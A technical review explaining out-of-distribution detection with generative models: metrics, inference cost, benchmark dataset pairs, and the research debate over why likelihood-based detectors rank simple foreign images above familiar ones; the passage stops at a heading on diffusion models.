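# Generative Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Their Inference Cost

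## What out-of-distribution detection is and how it is measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that do not resemble a machine-learning model's training data. A model trained on chest X-rays will return an answer for a photograph of a cat because it does not ordinarily check whether the input makes sense. An OOD detector adds that check and can hold the input back or pass it to a person. Some detectors use generative models, which learn the patterns in a dataset well enough to produce new examples.

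The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which Harrison.ai, a medical-imaging company, showed its X-ray model an AI-generated X-ray of an apple inside a human chest. The model reported a left breast prosthesis and gave the same reading with high confidence when challenged. The mistake is understandable because an apple and an implant share features on an X-ray, and the model had learned only about implants. The model's confidence does sometimes drop on unusual inputs. It fell to 0.76 on Röntgen's 1895 X-ray of a hand, compared with 0.80 or more on ordinary cases. But Harrison.ai concludes that no confidence signal can fully remove the problem, and its system rejects inputs that it identifies as OOD.

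*A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), from the company VUNO, concerns software that reads photographs of the retina. Pictures of the outside of the eye, and even chest X-rays, can be given to it by mistake, and the software may still give a diagnosis.

### Familiar and foreign inputs

An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same distribution as the reference data, usually the training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark suite, found that earlier papers had not formally defined the term OOD and proposed a strict definition. Under it, a distribution is OOD if nearly all of its probability falls in regions where the reference distribution has almost none. For example, pictures of cars are OOD if the reference data are pictures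 of animals. Everyday usage is looser and allows the two distributions to overlap. When they do, no detector can separate them perfectly.

Inputs can differ from the training data in two ways. Under semantic shift, the subject is new, as when a classifier of cats and dogs is given a picture of a bicycle. Under covariate shift, the subject stays the same but its appearance changes, as in a blurred photograph of a dog. Zhang and colleagues count the blurred dog as ID because a good classifier should still recognise it. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, agree for most purposes but make an exception for high-risk uses such as medical imaging, where a model should reject any input that differs from its training data. The boundary between ID and OOD therefore depends on the application. A generative model trained on unlabelled images cannot determine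 this boundary on its own, because it has no information about which changes would alter the label. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as independent axes and points out that OOD benchmarks do not specify which shift they are meant to capture.

Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the ID data and are harder to detect. The usual example uses CIFAR-10 as the ID data. It contains small photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, birds and trucks. CIFAR-100 contains similar photographs in a hundred classes, so its images are near-OOD. Images of digits or textures differ from CIFAR-10 in both subject and low-level statistics, and Zhang and colleagues call them far-OOD. ImageNet's thousand classes leave no clean semantic boundary, so Zhang and colleagues classify other datasets as near- or far-OOD by how well existing detectors perform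 on them, with the harder datasets counted as near.

Several related fields work on much the same problem as OOD detection. Anomaly detection looks for departures from one notion of normal, such as a defect on an assembly line, and does not sort normal inputs into classes. Novelty detection is harder to define. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022) gives an example in which horses are normal, a zebra is an anomaly and a new breed of horse is a novelty. Yang and colleagues distinguish the two largely by how they treat an unfamiliar input, which is something to learn from in novelty detection and an error or a fraud in anomaly detection. Most OOD research assumes a classifier that must also label familiar inputs correctly. Generative detectors need no labels, which makes them close to anomaly detection in practice, and Yang and colleagues exempt density-based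 methods from the classification requirement.

### What each kind of generative model can compute

A detector needs a number from the model for each input. One obvious candidate is the likelihood, the probability density that the model assigns to the input, usually given as a logarithm. Likelihood has a serious flaw, however. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) notes that models can assign higher likelihoods to foreign inputs than to familiar ones. Another candidate is reconstruction error, the distance between an input and the model's attempt to reproduce it. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), this approach assumes that OOD inputs have different semantic features from ID data, which should show up when an input is compared with its reconstruction. The type of model determines which numbers are available and how many network passes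 (runs of an input through the network) they take.

An autoregressive model treats an image as a sequence of values and predicts each from the ones before it. Multiplying the predicted probabilities gives the exact likelihood:

$$p(x)=\prod_i p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

For an existing image, the usual designs compute every factor in a single pass, because all the values are already known. Generating an image is far slower, because the model has to produce each value before it can predict the next, and a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values.

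A normalizing flow is a chain of invertible transformations that carries an image $x$ to a point $f(x)$ with the same number of dimensions, arranged so that these points follow a simple distribution $p_Z$ such as a Gaussian. The likelihood is again exact:

$$\log p(x)=\log p_Z(f(x))+\log\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The second term accounts for how much the transformation stretches or squeezes space around $x$. Designers choose transformations that make this term easy to compute, so one pass is enough. A flow is invertible, so it reconstructs every input perfectly, including out-of-distribution inputs, which makes its reconstruction error useless for detection.

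A variational autoencoder (VAE) pairs an encoder, which turns an image into a distribution $q(z|x)$ over compact codes, with a decoder, which turns a code back into an image. The exact likelihood would require an integral over all possible codes, which is out of reach, so the VAE works with a lower bound:

$$\log p(x)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)]-\mathrm{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z))$$

The first term is high when the decoder can rebuild the image from its code. The second term subtracts a penalty when the distribution of codes for this image differs from the prior $p(z)$. Estimating the bound takes one encoder pass and one decoder pass, which also produce a reconstruction of the image. Sampling more codes makes the estimate less noisy, but each extra code requires another decoder pass.

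A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, which turns random codes into images, against a discriminator, which learns to tell generated images from real ones. A GAN gives no likelihood for an input. A detector can instead use the discriminator's output, which takes one pass, or search for the code whose image is closest to the input and use the remaining distance as the reconstruction error. The search may take hundreds of sequential steps, each with a forward and a backward pass. Some designs add an encoder that estimates the code directly, which reduces this to two or three passes.

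A diffusion model learns to remove noise. Training mixes each image $x$ with Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ to make a noisy copy,

$$x_t=\alpha_t x+\beta_t\varepsilon,$$

where $t$ marks the noise level. At the clean end $\alpha_t=1$ and $\beta_t=0$; at the other end the values swap and only noise remains. This is the forward process. A network called the denoiser, $D$, takes the noisy copy and the noise level and estimates the clean image, and training minimises the average squared error $\|D(x_t,t)-x\|^2$. Many implementations predict the noise instead, which is equivalent after rearrangement. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, over anything from tens of passes to a thousand.

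For a given input, one pass at one noise level already produces a reconstruction. The same pass also gives the score function, the gradient of the log density with respect to the input, which points towards more probable images. The link is Tweedie's formula, which Javid and colleagues use and which rearranges to

$$\nabla\log p_t(x_t)=\frac{\alpha_t D(x_t,t)-x_t}{\beta_t^2}.$$

Here $p_t$ is the density of noisy images at that noise level, and the formula is exact only for an ideal denoiser. Likelihood takes more computation. A weighted average of denoising errors over many noise levels gives a lower bound on it. To estimate the likelihood itself, a detector must follow the input step by step to pure noise, which commonly takes tens or hundreds of sequential passes.

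Flow matching trains a network to predict a velocity. In the common version, training draws a straight line from a noise sample to an image, and the network learns the direction and speed of movement at each point along it. Following these velocities from noise generates an image. To compute an input's likelihood, up to numerical error, a detector follows them backwards from the input and adds up how much the flow expands or contracts along the way. This again takes tens or hundreds of sequential passes, each with extra computation for the expansion term. When the noise is Gaussian, a simple formula converts the velocity into a score function and a denoised image, so one pass gives a detector much the same information as one pass of a diffusion model.

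### From a number to a decision

The detector turns the model's output into an OOD score, which is higher for more foreign inputs. With likelihood this is the negative log-likelihood; with reconstruction it can be the error itself. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Train the generative model on ID data.
2. Compute OOD scores for held-out ID inputs that played no part in training.
3. Set the threshold so that a chosen share of them, usually 95%, falls below it.
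4. Reject any new input whose OOD score lies above the threshold.

The held-out data matter because a model may fit its training images better than new images of the same kind. A threshold set on the training images would then reject too many in-distribution inputs. The procedure doesn't need OOD examples, which is useful because nobody can list in advance every kind of input that might appear. However, Zhang and colleagues point to earlier work that tuned its settings on the test data, including the OOD images. *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation*, which covers a deployed model and clinical data from 73 sites in eight countries, also warns that a threshold may perform worse after a model update and need recalibration.

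Two metrics summarise a detector's performance. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a random ID input. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

Suppose twenty familiar images get OOD scores of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 20, and five foreign images get 6.5, 15.5, 22, 25 and 40. That makes 100 pairs of one foreign and one familiar image. The foreign image at 6.5 scores higher than 6 familiar ones, the one at 15.5 scores higher than 15, and the other three score higher than all 20. The foreign image therefore has the higher score in 81 of the 100 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.81. A threshold of 19.5 accepts nineteen of the twenty familiar images, or 95%. Two of the five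 foreign images also fall below it, so the FPR95 is 40%.

A second detector gives the foreign images scores of 16.1, 16.3, 16.5, 16.7 and 17.5. They outrank 16, 16, 16, 16 and 17 familiar images, which again totals 81. The AUROC is therefore unchanged, but all five foreign images pass the threshold, so FPR95 is 100%. The practical weakness of AUROC is that it covers every possible threshold, while a deployed detector uses only one. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement-learning agents, makes the same point.

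Papers define FPR95 in two opposite ways. The definition above matches *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017). In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), the threshold is instead set to catch 95% of the OOD inputs, and FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that raise a false alarm. To catch at least 95% of the five foreign images, the first detector above must catch all five. Its threshold then drops to just below 6.5, fourteen of the twenty familiar images trigger false alarms, and FPR95 becomes 70%. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) notes that papers that cite one another switch between the two definitions without explanation. Even the first version of the *OpenOOD* (2022) benchmark and its successor differ in which class they treat as positive. AUROC is the same whichever class is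 positive.

Neither figure depends on how rare foreign inputs are, but in use their rarity strongly affects what share of alarms are real. If one input in a thousand is foreign and the detector has an FPR95 of 40%, then out of 100,000 inputs it catches 60 of the 100 foreign ones and also rejects about 5,000 familiar ones, so roughly one alarm in 84 is real. The test sets in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* had one foreign example for every five familiar ones.

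### What one answer costs

Papers measure inference cost in three ways. The number of function evaluations (NFE) is how many times the network runs to produce one answer. Latency is the time between receiving an input and returning an answer. Throughput is how many inputs a system handles per second when it processes many together.

NFE is easy to count and does not depend on the hardware, but a pass through a small network counts the same as a pass through a huge one. NFE also doesn't show whether the passes depend on one another. If each pass needs the result of the one before, the passes have to run in sequence and their times add up. Independent passes can run as one batch. A graphics processor has thousands of arithmetic units, and a single small image leaves many of them idle, so a batch may take little longer than one pass until all the units are busy.

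Javid and colleagues report timings, for one image at a time on an Nvidia A100 processor, that show how much running passes in parallel can reduce latency. The detector DiffPath makes 10 passes in sequence and takes 0.29 seconds, while their own detector, DUO, makes 197 passes, most of them independent, and takes 0.28 seconds. This advantage disappears when a queue of images keeps the processor full, because no idle units are left to run the extra passes. If the networks are the same size, 197 passes require nearly twenty times the arithmetic of 10. That difference matters for a service that filters millions of uploads, but not for a hospital that checks one scan as it arrives.

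Measured latency also depends on when timing starts. VUNO's researchers timed a standard image network, ResNet-18, from when the model began loading to when it gave its final answer. At their highest resolution, this took 214 milliseconds on a graphics processor. Loading the model and the image took 198 milliseconds, and the network's forward pass took 7. A system that keeps its model in memory would avoid much of the loading time.

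Scoring an input can take much more or much less computation than generating a sample, depending on the model. An autoregressive model scores an image in one pass but may need thousands of passes to generate one. A GAN generates an image in one pass but can need hundreds of steps to find the latent code that best matches a given image. A diffusion model generates slowly, but a detector can score an image by running the denoiser at only a few noise levels. Faster generation therefore helps only detectors that generate something as part of scoring. One of these is LMD, which repeatedly corrupts an image and uses a diffusion model to restore it. In the same comparison, it needed 10,000 passes and 191 seconds to score a single image.

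### The standard image pairs

Much of the evidence on generative detectors comes from four datasets of small colour images: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (house-number digits cropped from street photographs) and CelebA (celebrity faces). Javid and colleagues use each in turn as the ID data and the other three as OOD data, which makes twelve pairs.

These pairs vary widely in difficulty. With CelebA as the ID data and CIFAR-10 as the foreign data, three of the thirteen detectors reach an AUROC of 1.000. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as foreign, eleven of the thirteen score between 0.476 and 0.618, close to guessing. Swapping those two datasets changes the results, and no detector then scores above 0.657. An average over the twelve pairs mixes near-perfect results with near-random ones, so it is a poor guide to performance in any particular use.

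Errors in data preparation can also distort results for a pair of datasets. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet, another common source of out-of-distribution images, because they overlapped with CIFAR. They also dropped two popular test sets because obvious artefacts in the images made detection trivial.

The design has other gaps. The images are tiny, and accuracy and timing results may not carry over to larger ones, because a 256 by 256 image has 64 times as many pixels as a 32 by 32 one. Most of the pairs differ in both subject and appearance, so it is unclear which of the two a detector picked up. Every foreign image is also foreign as a whole, unlike the chest X-ray with the apple, which looked ordinary except for that one object. The label "foreign" refers to the dataset an image came from, whereas a hospital wants to know whether its model will get a particular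 scan wrong. *A Real-World Evaluation of Failure Detection for Liver CT Segmentation* finds the same mismatch in medical imaging, where most tests define OOD by disease type, artificial perturbation or change of domain and rarely check whether the detector flags the model's actual failures.

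## Why a model's likelihood can rank foreign inputs above familiar ones

The simplest way to turn a generative model into a detector is to reject inputs to which it assigns a low likelihood. Christopher Bishop proposed this rule in 1994 in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*. The rule assumes that inputs unlike the training data receive low density. This is plausible because a probability density must integrate to one over all possible inputs, so raising it on the training data must lower it elsewhere.

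In 2018 two groups of researchers found that image models often give higher likelihoods to foreign inputs than to familiar ones. For example, models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs. Researchers have since offered many explanations. Most of these explanations are compatible, but they differ on whether a perfect model would make the same mistake.

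### What the experiments found

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow, a normalizing flow, separately on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale images of clothing. They computed each model's likelihoods for held-out images from its own dataset and for images from a foreign one: SVHN house numbers for the CIFAR-10 model, and MNIST handwritten digits for the Fashion-MNIST model.

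They reported the results in bits per dimension, the number of bits per pixel value that an ideal compressor based on the model would need:

$$\text{bits per dimension}=-\frac{\log_2 p(x)}{d}$$

Here $d$ is the number of values in the image, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN and 784 for the greyscale datasets. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

| Glow trained on | Familiar test images | Foreign images | Same foreign images, under a Glow trained on their own dataset |
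|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) | 2.057 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) | 1.262 |

The gap of 1.075 bits is per dimension. Over an image's 3,072 dimensions it comes to about 3,300 bits, so a typical SVHN image has roughly $2^{3300}$ times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 test image. Overfitting can't explain the gap, because even the CIFAR-10 training images needed 3.386 bits per dimension, more than the SVHN images did. A few unusual images can't explain it either, because the whole histogram of SVHN likelihoods lay to the right of CIFAR-10's.

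The same thing happened with other data and other models. A Glow trained on CelebA assigned higher likelihood to SVHN than to CelebA. One trained on ImageNet assigned higher likelihood to SVHN by a wide margin, and to the two CIFAR datasets by a small one, than to ImageNet. The problem also occurred with a VAE and with PixelCNN, which is an autoregressive model. Averaging five separately trained Glows made almost no difference, and stopping training early would not have helped, because SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout training. An image of one constant colour had the highest likelihood of all under the CIFAR-10 model, at 0.589 bits per dimension. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, independently found the CIFAR-10 result, also with Glow.

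The mistake disappears when the training and test datasets are swapped. In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) measured an AUROC of 0.063, far worse than guessing, for a flow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, but 0.987 with the datasets swapped. Treating high likelihood as the sign of a foreign input would therefore fix the first case but ruin the second, and the operator of a deployed detector doesn't know in advance which kind of foreign input will arrive.

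Whether a model's likelihood can detect a foreign dataset also depends on the training data. In *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022), a VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST has an AUROC of 0.165 against MNIST but 0.998 against SVHN, the house-number dataset that models trained on CIFAR-10 fail to detect. This failure persists in newer work on flows. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reproduces it for flows trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA, and *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) reports an AUROC below 0.10 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

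### Which part of the likelihood goes wrong

A flow's log-likelihood is the sum of the latent density, $\log p_Z(f(x))$, and a volume term, which accounts for how much the flow stretches space around the image. Computing the two separately shows where the extra likelihood comes from. Nalisnick and colleagues did this for their CIFAR-10 model. The latent density was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, as it should be, but the volume term was much higher and outweighed this difference.

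That made the volume term the most likely cause. To test this, they trained a version of Glow in which the volume term is the same for every input and so cannot affect the ranking. SVHN still received the higher likelihood. The volume term therefore produces the wrong ranking in an ordinary Glow, but removing its influence doesn't correct the ranking.

A VAE is harder to analyze because it computes only a lower bound on the log-likelihood. The exact value exceeds the bound by $\mathrm{KL}(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|x))$, the gap between the encoder's distribution of codes and the correct one, which can't be computed directly. If the encoder does worse on foreign images, the bound falls further below their true log-likelihood. That should help detection, but foreign digits still score higher than familiar images. Because this unknown error complicates any comparison, most of the later analysis concerns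 flows.

### High density without high probability

A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gives images of house numbers a very high density but never generates one. This is possible because the probability of a region is its average density multiplied by its volume, and in high dimensions volumes differ so much that they can outweigh enormous differences in density.

A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions shows how. Its log density is

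$$\log p(x)=-\tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi-\tfrac12\|x\|^2,$$

so it depends only on the distance from the centre. The squared distance of a random sample is a sum of 3,072 squared numbers that each average 1. It therefore averages 3,072, with a standard deviation of about 78. Nearly every sample lies within about 2 units of radius $\sqrt{3072}\approx 55.4$. At the centre itself $\|x\|^2$ is zero, so the log density there is 3,072/2 = 1,536 nats higher than at a typical sample (a nat is the unit of natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). The centre is some $10^{667}$ times as dense as the places where the samples fall.

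Samples rarely fall near the centre because that region has almost no volume. The volume of a thin shell at radius $r$ grows in proportion to $r^{3071}$, while the density falls in proportion to $e^{-r^2/2}$. Their product peaks sharply near $r = 55.4$.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed that image models behave in the same way. The region where nearly all samples fall is the typical set. For a single input, it contains every $x$ that satisfies

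$$\left|-\log p(x)-H\right|\le\epsilon,$$

where $H$ is the entropy, the average of $-\log p(x)$ over samples, and $\epsilon$ is a tolerance. On this account SVHN images resemble the centre of the Gaussian: they are denser than the samples but outside the typical set. The all-black image fits the pattern. It had the highest density of any input tested on the Fashion-MNIST model, which never generates all-black images.

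In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) fitted a much simpler model to the pixels, a multivariate Gaussian that captures only their averages and pairwise correlations. Its likelihood had an AUROC of 0.02 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.03 for CelebA against SVHN. A ranking failure this extreme can therefore occur without a neural network, so it is weak evidence that a deep model has learned its training distribution badly.

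The Gaussian shell only loosely describes Glow's latent space, though. Glow's latent density was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, which puts the SVHN images slightly farther from the centre. If SVHN images had landed at the exact centre and CIFAR-10 images at radius 55.4, the difference of 1,536 nats, or 0.72 bits per dimension, would have accounted for about two-thirds of the observed gap. Choi and colleagues found that their Glows placed CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA at average radii between 42 and 54, so even the familiar images were, on average, off the expected shell. A detector that measured distance from the shell also did worse than their own method, which penalises disagreement among several models.

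Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, object to using the typical set to decide which inputs are foreign. Suppose a coin with a 75% chance of heads is flipped 100 times. Typical sequences contain about 75 heads. A sequence of 100 heads is atypical, but it is about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 75. Replacing one of those sequences in the typical set with 100 heads gives a set of the same size with slightly more probability. The requirement that the set be small and probable therefore doesn't force a detector to reject 100 heads. Typicality explains why a model almost never generates its densest images, but it doesn't prove that those images are foreign.

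### Why simple images gain the most

In the dataset pairs where likelihood fails, the foreign images are simpler than the training images. SVHN has large areas of even colour, and MNIST is mostly black. Researchers have described this simplicity as low variance, easily predicted pixels, low entropy and low intrinsic dimension.

Nalisnick and colleagues began with variance. They approximated the log density by a quadratic around a point $x_0$ and assumed that both datasets have their average there. The advantage of a foreign distribution $q$ over the training distribution $p^*$ is then

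$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)]\approx\tfrac12\operatorname{Tr}\left\{\nabla^2\log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q-\Sigma_{p^*})\right\}.$$

The matrices $\Sigma$ describe how widely each dataset spreads, and $\nabla^2\log p$ describes how the log density curves. If the density decreases in every direction from $x_0$, data that stay closer to $x_0$ have a higher average log density. SVHN does stay closer, and the paper describes it as a dataset that "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. Summed over pixel positions, SVHN's variances in the three colour channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6, compared with 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10.

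For the Glow with a constant volume term, the formula predicts that SVHN will get the higher likelihood whatever weights the network learns, which would explain why averaging five models made no difference. It also correctly predicts that fading an image towards grey raises its likelihood. But the calculation is rough because it relies on a quadratic approximation around one point, and the full prediction covers only the constant-volume model.

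Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, looked for a cause in the network's design. Flows such as Glow are built from coupling layers. Each layer leaves one part of the image, $a$, unchanged and uses it to transform the rest, $b$:

$$b_{\text{new}}=e^{s(a)}\odot\bigl(b+t(a)\bigr)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies value by value, and a small neural network computes the shift $t$ and the scale $s$. The layer's contribution to the volume term is the sum of the values in $s$, so training favours a large $s$. But a large $s$ also magnifies the output, which moves it away from the centre of the Gaussian and lowers the latent density. The volume term and the latent density can both be high only when $-t$ predicts $b$ closely, leaving almost nothing to magnify. An image therefore gets a high likelihood whenever the layers can predict one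 part of it from the other.

In the usual design, the two parts of the image interlock like the squares of a checkerboard, so a layer can predict each pixel from its neighbours. This works on almost any image, and best where colours are even. Layers trained on images of clothing easily predicted the missing pixels of handwritten digits.

When Kirichenko and colleagues split the image into a top half and a bottom half instead, neighbouring pixels no longer helped much, but later layers still predicted digits almost perfectly. The first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and the next layer decoded it.

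They then added a narrow bottleneck to the network inside each layer, which made both tricks harder. For Fashion-MNIST, this reversed the ranking, so clothing received higher likelihoods than digits. For CelebA, it narrowed the gap, but SVHN's likelihoods were still slightly higher.

They also trained flows on image features from EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, instead of on pixels. AUROC was close to 1 with CelebA or SVHN as the familiar data, and 0.73 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The features still have 1,792 dimensions, compared with 3,072 pixel values, so high dimensionality alone can't be the cause of the failure.

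*Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) extends the case beyond flows. Several kinds of deep model rank the CIFAR-10 test images from simple to complex, even when they are trained on only the 10% of images with the lowest density, or on a single image. The spread of the training data can hardly explain this order, since a single image has no spread for other images to sit inside. The result suggests a bias toward simple images in the networks themselves.

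The entropy account starts from an identity. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, write the average log-likelihood of data from a distribution $Q$ under a model $P_\theta$ as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[\log p_\theta(x)]=-\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_\theta)-H(Q).$$

The KL divergence measures how badly the model fits the data, which is the quantity needed for detection. The entropy $H(Q)$ measures how varied the data are, regardless of the model. A dataset with low entropy can therefore receive a high likelihood from a model that fits it badly.

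Glow's results allow a rough estimate of both terms. If each Glow fits its own training distribution perfectly, its bits per dimension equal the entropy. SVHN then has an entropy of 2.057 and CIFAR-10 one of 3.464, a difference of 1.407. The CIFAR-10 model uses 2.389 bits per dimension on SVHN, so its misfit is 0.332. This misfit lowers SVHN's likelihood, as detection requires, but it would have to be more than four times as large to overcome the difference in entropy. For MNIST, the misfit is 0.571 and the difference in entropy is 1.696.

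Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem ran no experiments to measure the two terms, because entropy is very hard to estimate in high dimensions. Their identity is also always true, so it doesn't explain why the misfit is so small. The coupling layers do explain this, because they learn to predict pixels from their neighbours. That ability transfers to house numbers, so a CIFAR-10 model compresses them nearly as well as a model trained on house numbers does. The two explanations are compatible, and the bottleneck experiment shows that both matter. Changing the network was enough to reverse the likelihood ranking of clothing and digits, even though their entropies stayed the same.

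Kamkari and colleagues measure simplicity by local intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which an image can vary and still belong to the data. Their example is a three-dimensional model that mixes two Gaussian clusters. The familiar cluster is a thin sheet, wide in two directions, and the foreign cluster is a thin thread, wide in one. Suppose the spread is 1 in the wide directions and $10^{-7}$ in the thin ones, and the thread holds one-millionth of the probability. The centre of the thread then has about ten times the density of the centre of the sheet, yet only one sample in a million comes from the thread. Only simpler foreign data cause this failure, because if the foreign data had more dimensions than the familiar data, a high density would fill a large volume and the model would have to generate them often.

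A flow trained on Fashion-MNIST behaved as this account predicts. MNIST digits had higher likelihoods than clothing but lower estimated dimensions, and likelihood and dimension together separated the datasets clearly. But low dimension, low entropy, low variance and predictable pixels tend to occur together in real images, so success on the standard dataset pairs is weak evidence of which matters most.

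### Whether a perfect model would fail too

Researchers disagree more sharply about whether the failure comes from inaccurate models or from the likelihood rule itself. More accurate models will solve the problem if the rule is sound, but they may not if it is flawed.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath attribute this ranking to flaws in the models. They point out that nobody would expect to draw an image of a house number from the true CIFAR-10 distribution, even with infinitely many samples. If so, the true density of such an image is zero, and a perfect model would rank it below every familiar image.

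They also show that a small error can make foreign images more probable than familiar ones. Suppose a million familiar images are equally probable and there are 10,000 foreign ones. If a model takes slightly more than 1% of the probability from the familiar images and spreads it evenly over the foreign ones, each foreign image becomes more probable than any familiar image, but the average log-likelihood of familiar images drops by only about 0.01 nats. With 100 foreign images, about 0.01% of the probability is enough. A model can therefore generate excellent images and score well on held-out data while failing badly as a detector.

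These models can learn to give foreign inputs lower likelihood than familiar ones, but ordinary training doesn't find such solutions. Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows to raise the likelihood of one dataset while lowering that of another, and the flows learned to separate them. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath did the same with PixelCNN++ without reducing the likelihood of familiar images.

Kirichenko and colleagues prove that maximizing the likelihood of the training images does not force a model to give foreign images a lower likelihood. The training images are a finite set of points, so if the model's density is bounded, small enough balls around them contain hardly any of its probability. One can move the probability outside those balls onto any chosen foreign images, making the density there arbitrarily high, without changing the density inside the balls. The likelihood of the training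 images therefore stays the same.

The argument that the rule is flawed assumes the opposite, that the familiar distribution gives foreign images some density, however small. A perfect model can then be a worse detector than an inaccurate one. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath demonstrate this by treating a trained Glow as the true distribution and briefly training a second Glow on its samples. With CelebA as the foreign data, the true distribution had an AUROC of 0.96 and the poorer copy 0.98. They take this as a sign that datasets such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN should not be thought of as overlapping distributions.

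*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from a similar case, a Gaussian in one dimension. For instance, suppose familiar values follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and foreign values follow one with mean 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The true density of the familiar data ranks values by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of about 0.64. A model with its mean far to the left fits the familiar data poorly, but it ranks smaller values as more familiar, which is the best possible rule here and gives an AUROC of about 0.76. A density model has no information about where the foreign data lie, which is one reason some researchers prefer a ratio of two densities.

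Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, make the most general argument against the rule. A density depends on the coordinates that describe the data. If an invertible function $f$ changes the coordinates, the density becomes

$$p_{f(X)}(f(x))=p_X(x)\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}.$$

If $x$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the values 0.1 and 0.9 have the same density. Squaring $x$ turns these values into 0.01 and 0.81, and 0.01 then has nine times the density of 0.81. Squaring loses no information here and makes neither value more unusual. Image files usually store brightness on a curved scale, so converting pixel values to light intensity would also change which images have the highest density.

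The location of the Gaussian density's peak also depends on the coordinates. Describing each point by its distance $r$ and direction from the centre gives the density an extra factor of $r^{3071}$, which moves the peak from the centre to the shell.

For a wide class of distributions, some change of coordinates makes the density equal to 1 everywhere, so neither the likelihood rule nor the typicality test can tell inputs apart. Other changes can produce any ranking of the inputs. Le Lan and Dinh conclude from this that no method based on density alone can be reliable without assumptions about which coordinates are meaningful.

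Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath reply that a change of coordinates can't turn a density of zero into a positive one. If house numbers have zero density under the CIFAR-10 distribution, they rank lowest in every coordinate system. Le Lan and Dinh's proof assumes a positive density everywhere, so both arguments are correct under their own assumptions. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath acknowledge that theirs is untestable. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept part of it because, with a perfect model and no overlap between the distributions, the misfit term would be infinite and entropy could not outweigh it. The failures therefore suggest that poor fit plays some part.

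Kamkari and colleagues tested a flow trained on Fashion-MNIST and found that it gave its own generated images lower likelihoods than MNIST digits. The flow is the true distribution for those generated images, so poor fit can't explain the result. The test shows that the likelihood rule fails for a distribution that gives digits some density, as a flow with a Gaussian latent space does for every possible image. Kamkari and colleagues take this as evidence against poor fit as the general explanation, but the true distribution of clothing images may not give digits any density. The two camps therefore differ less in practice than they seem to. A model with no error might make the rule safe, but a nearly perfect one might not, because the errors that matter occupy so little volume that they barely affect ordinary training.

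### Diffusion models

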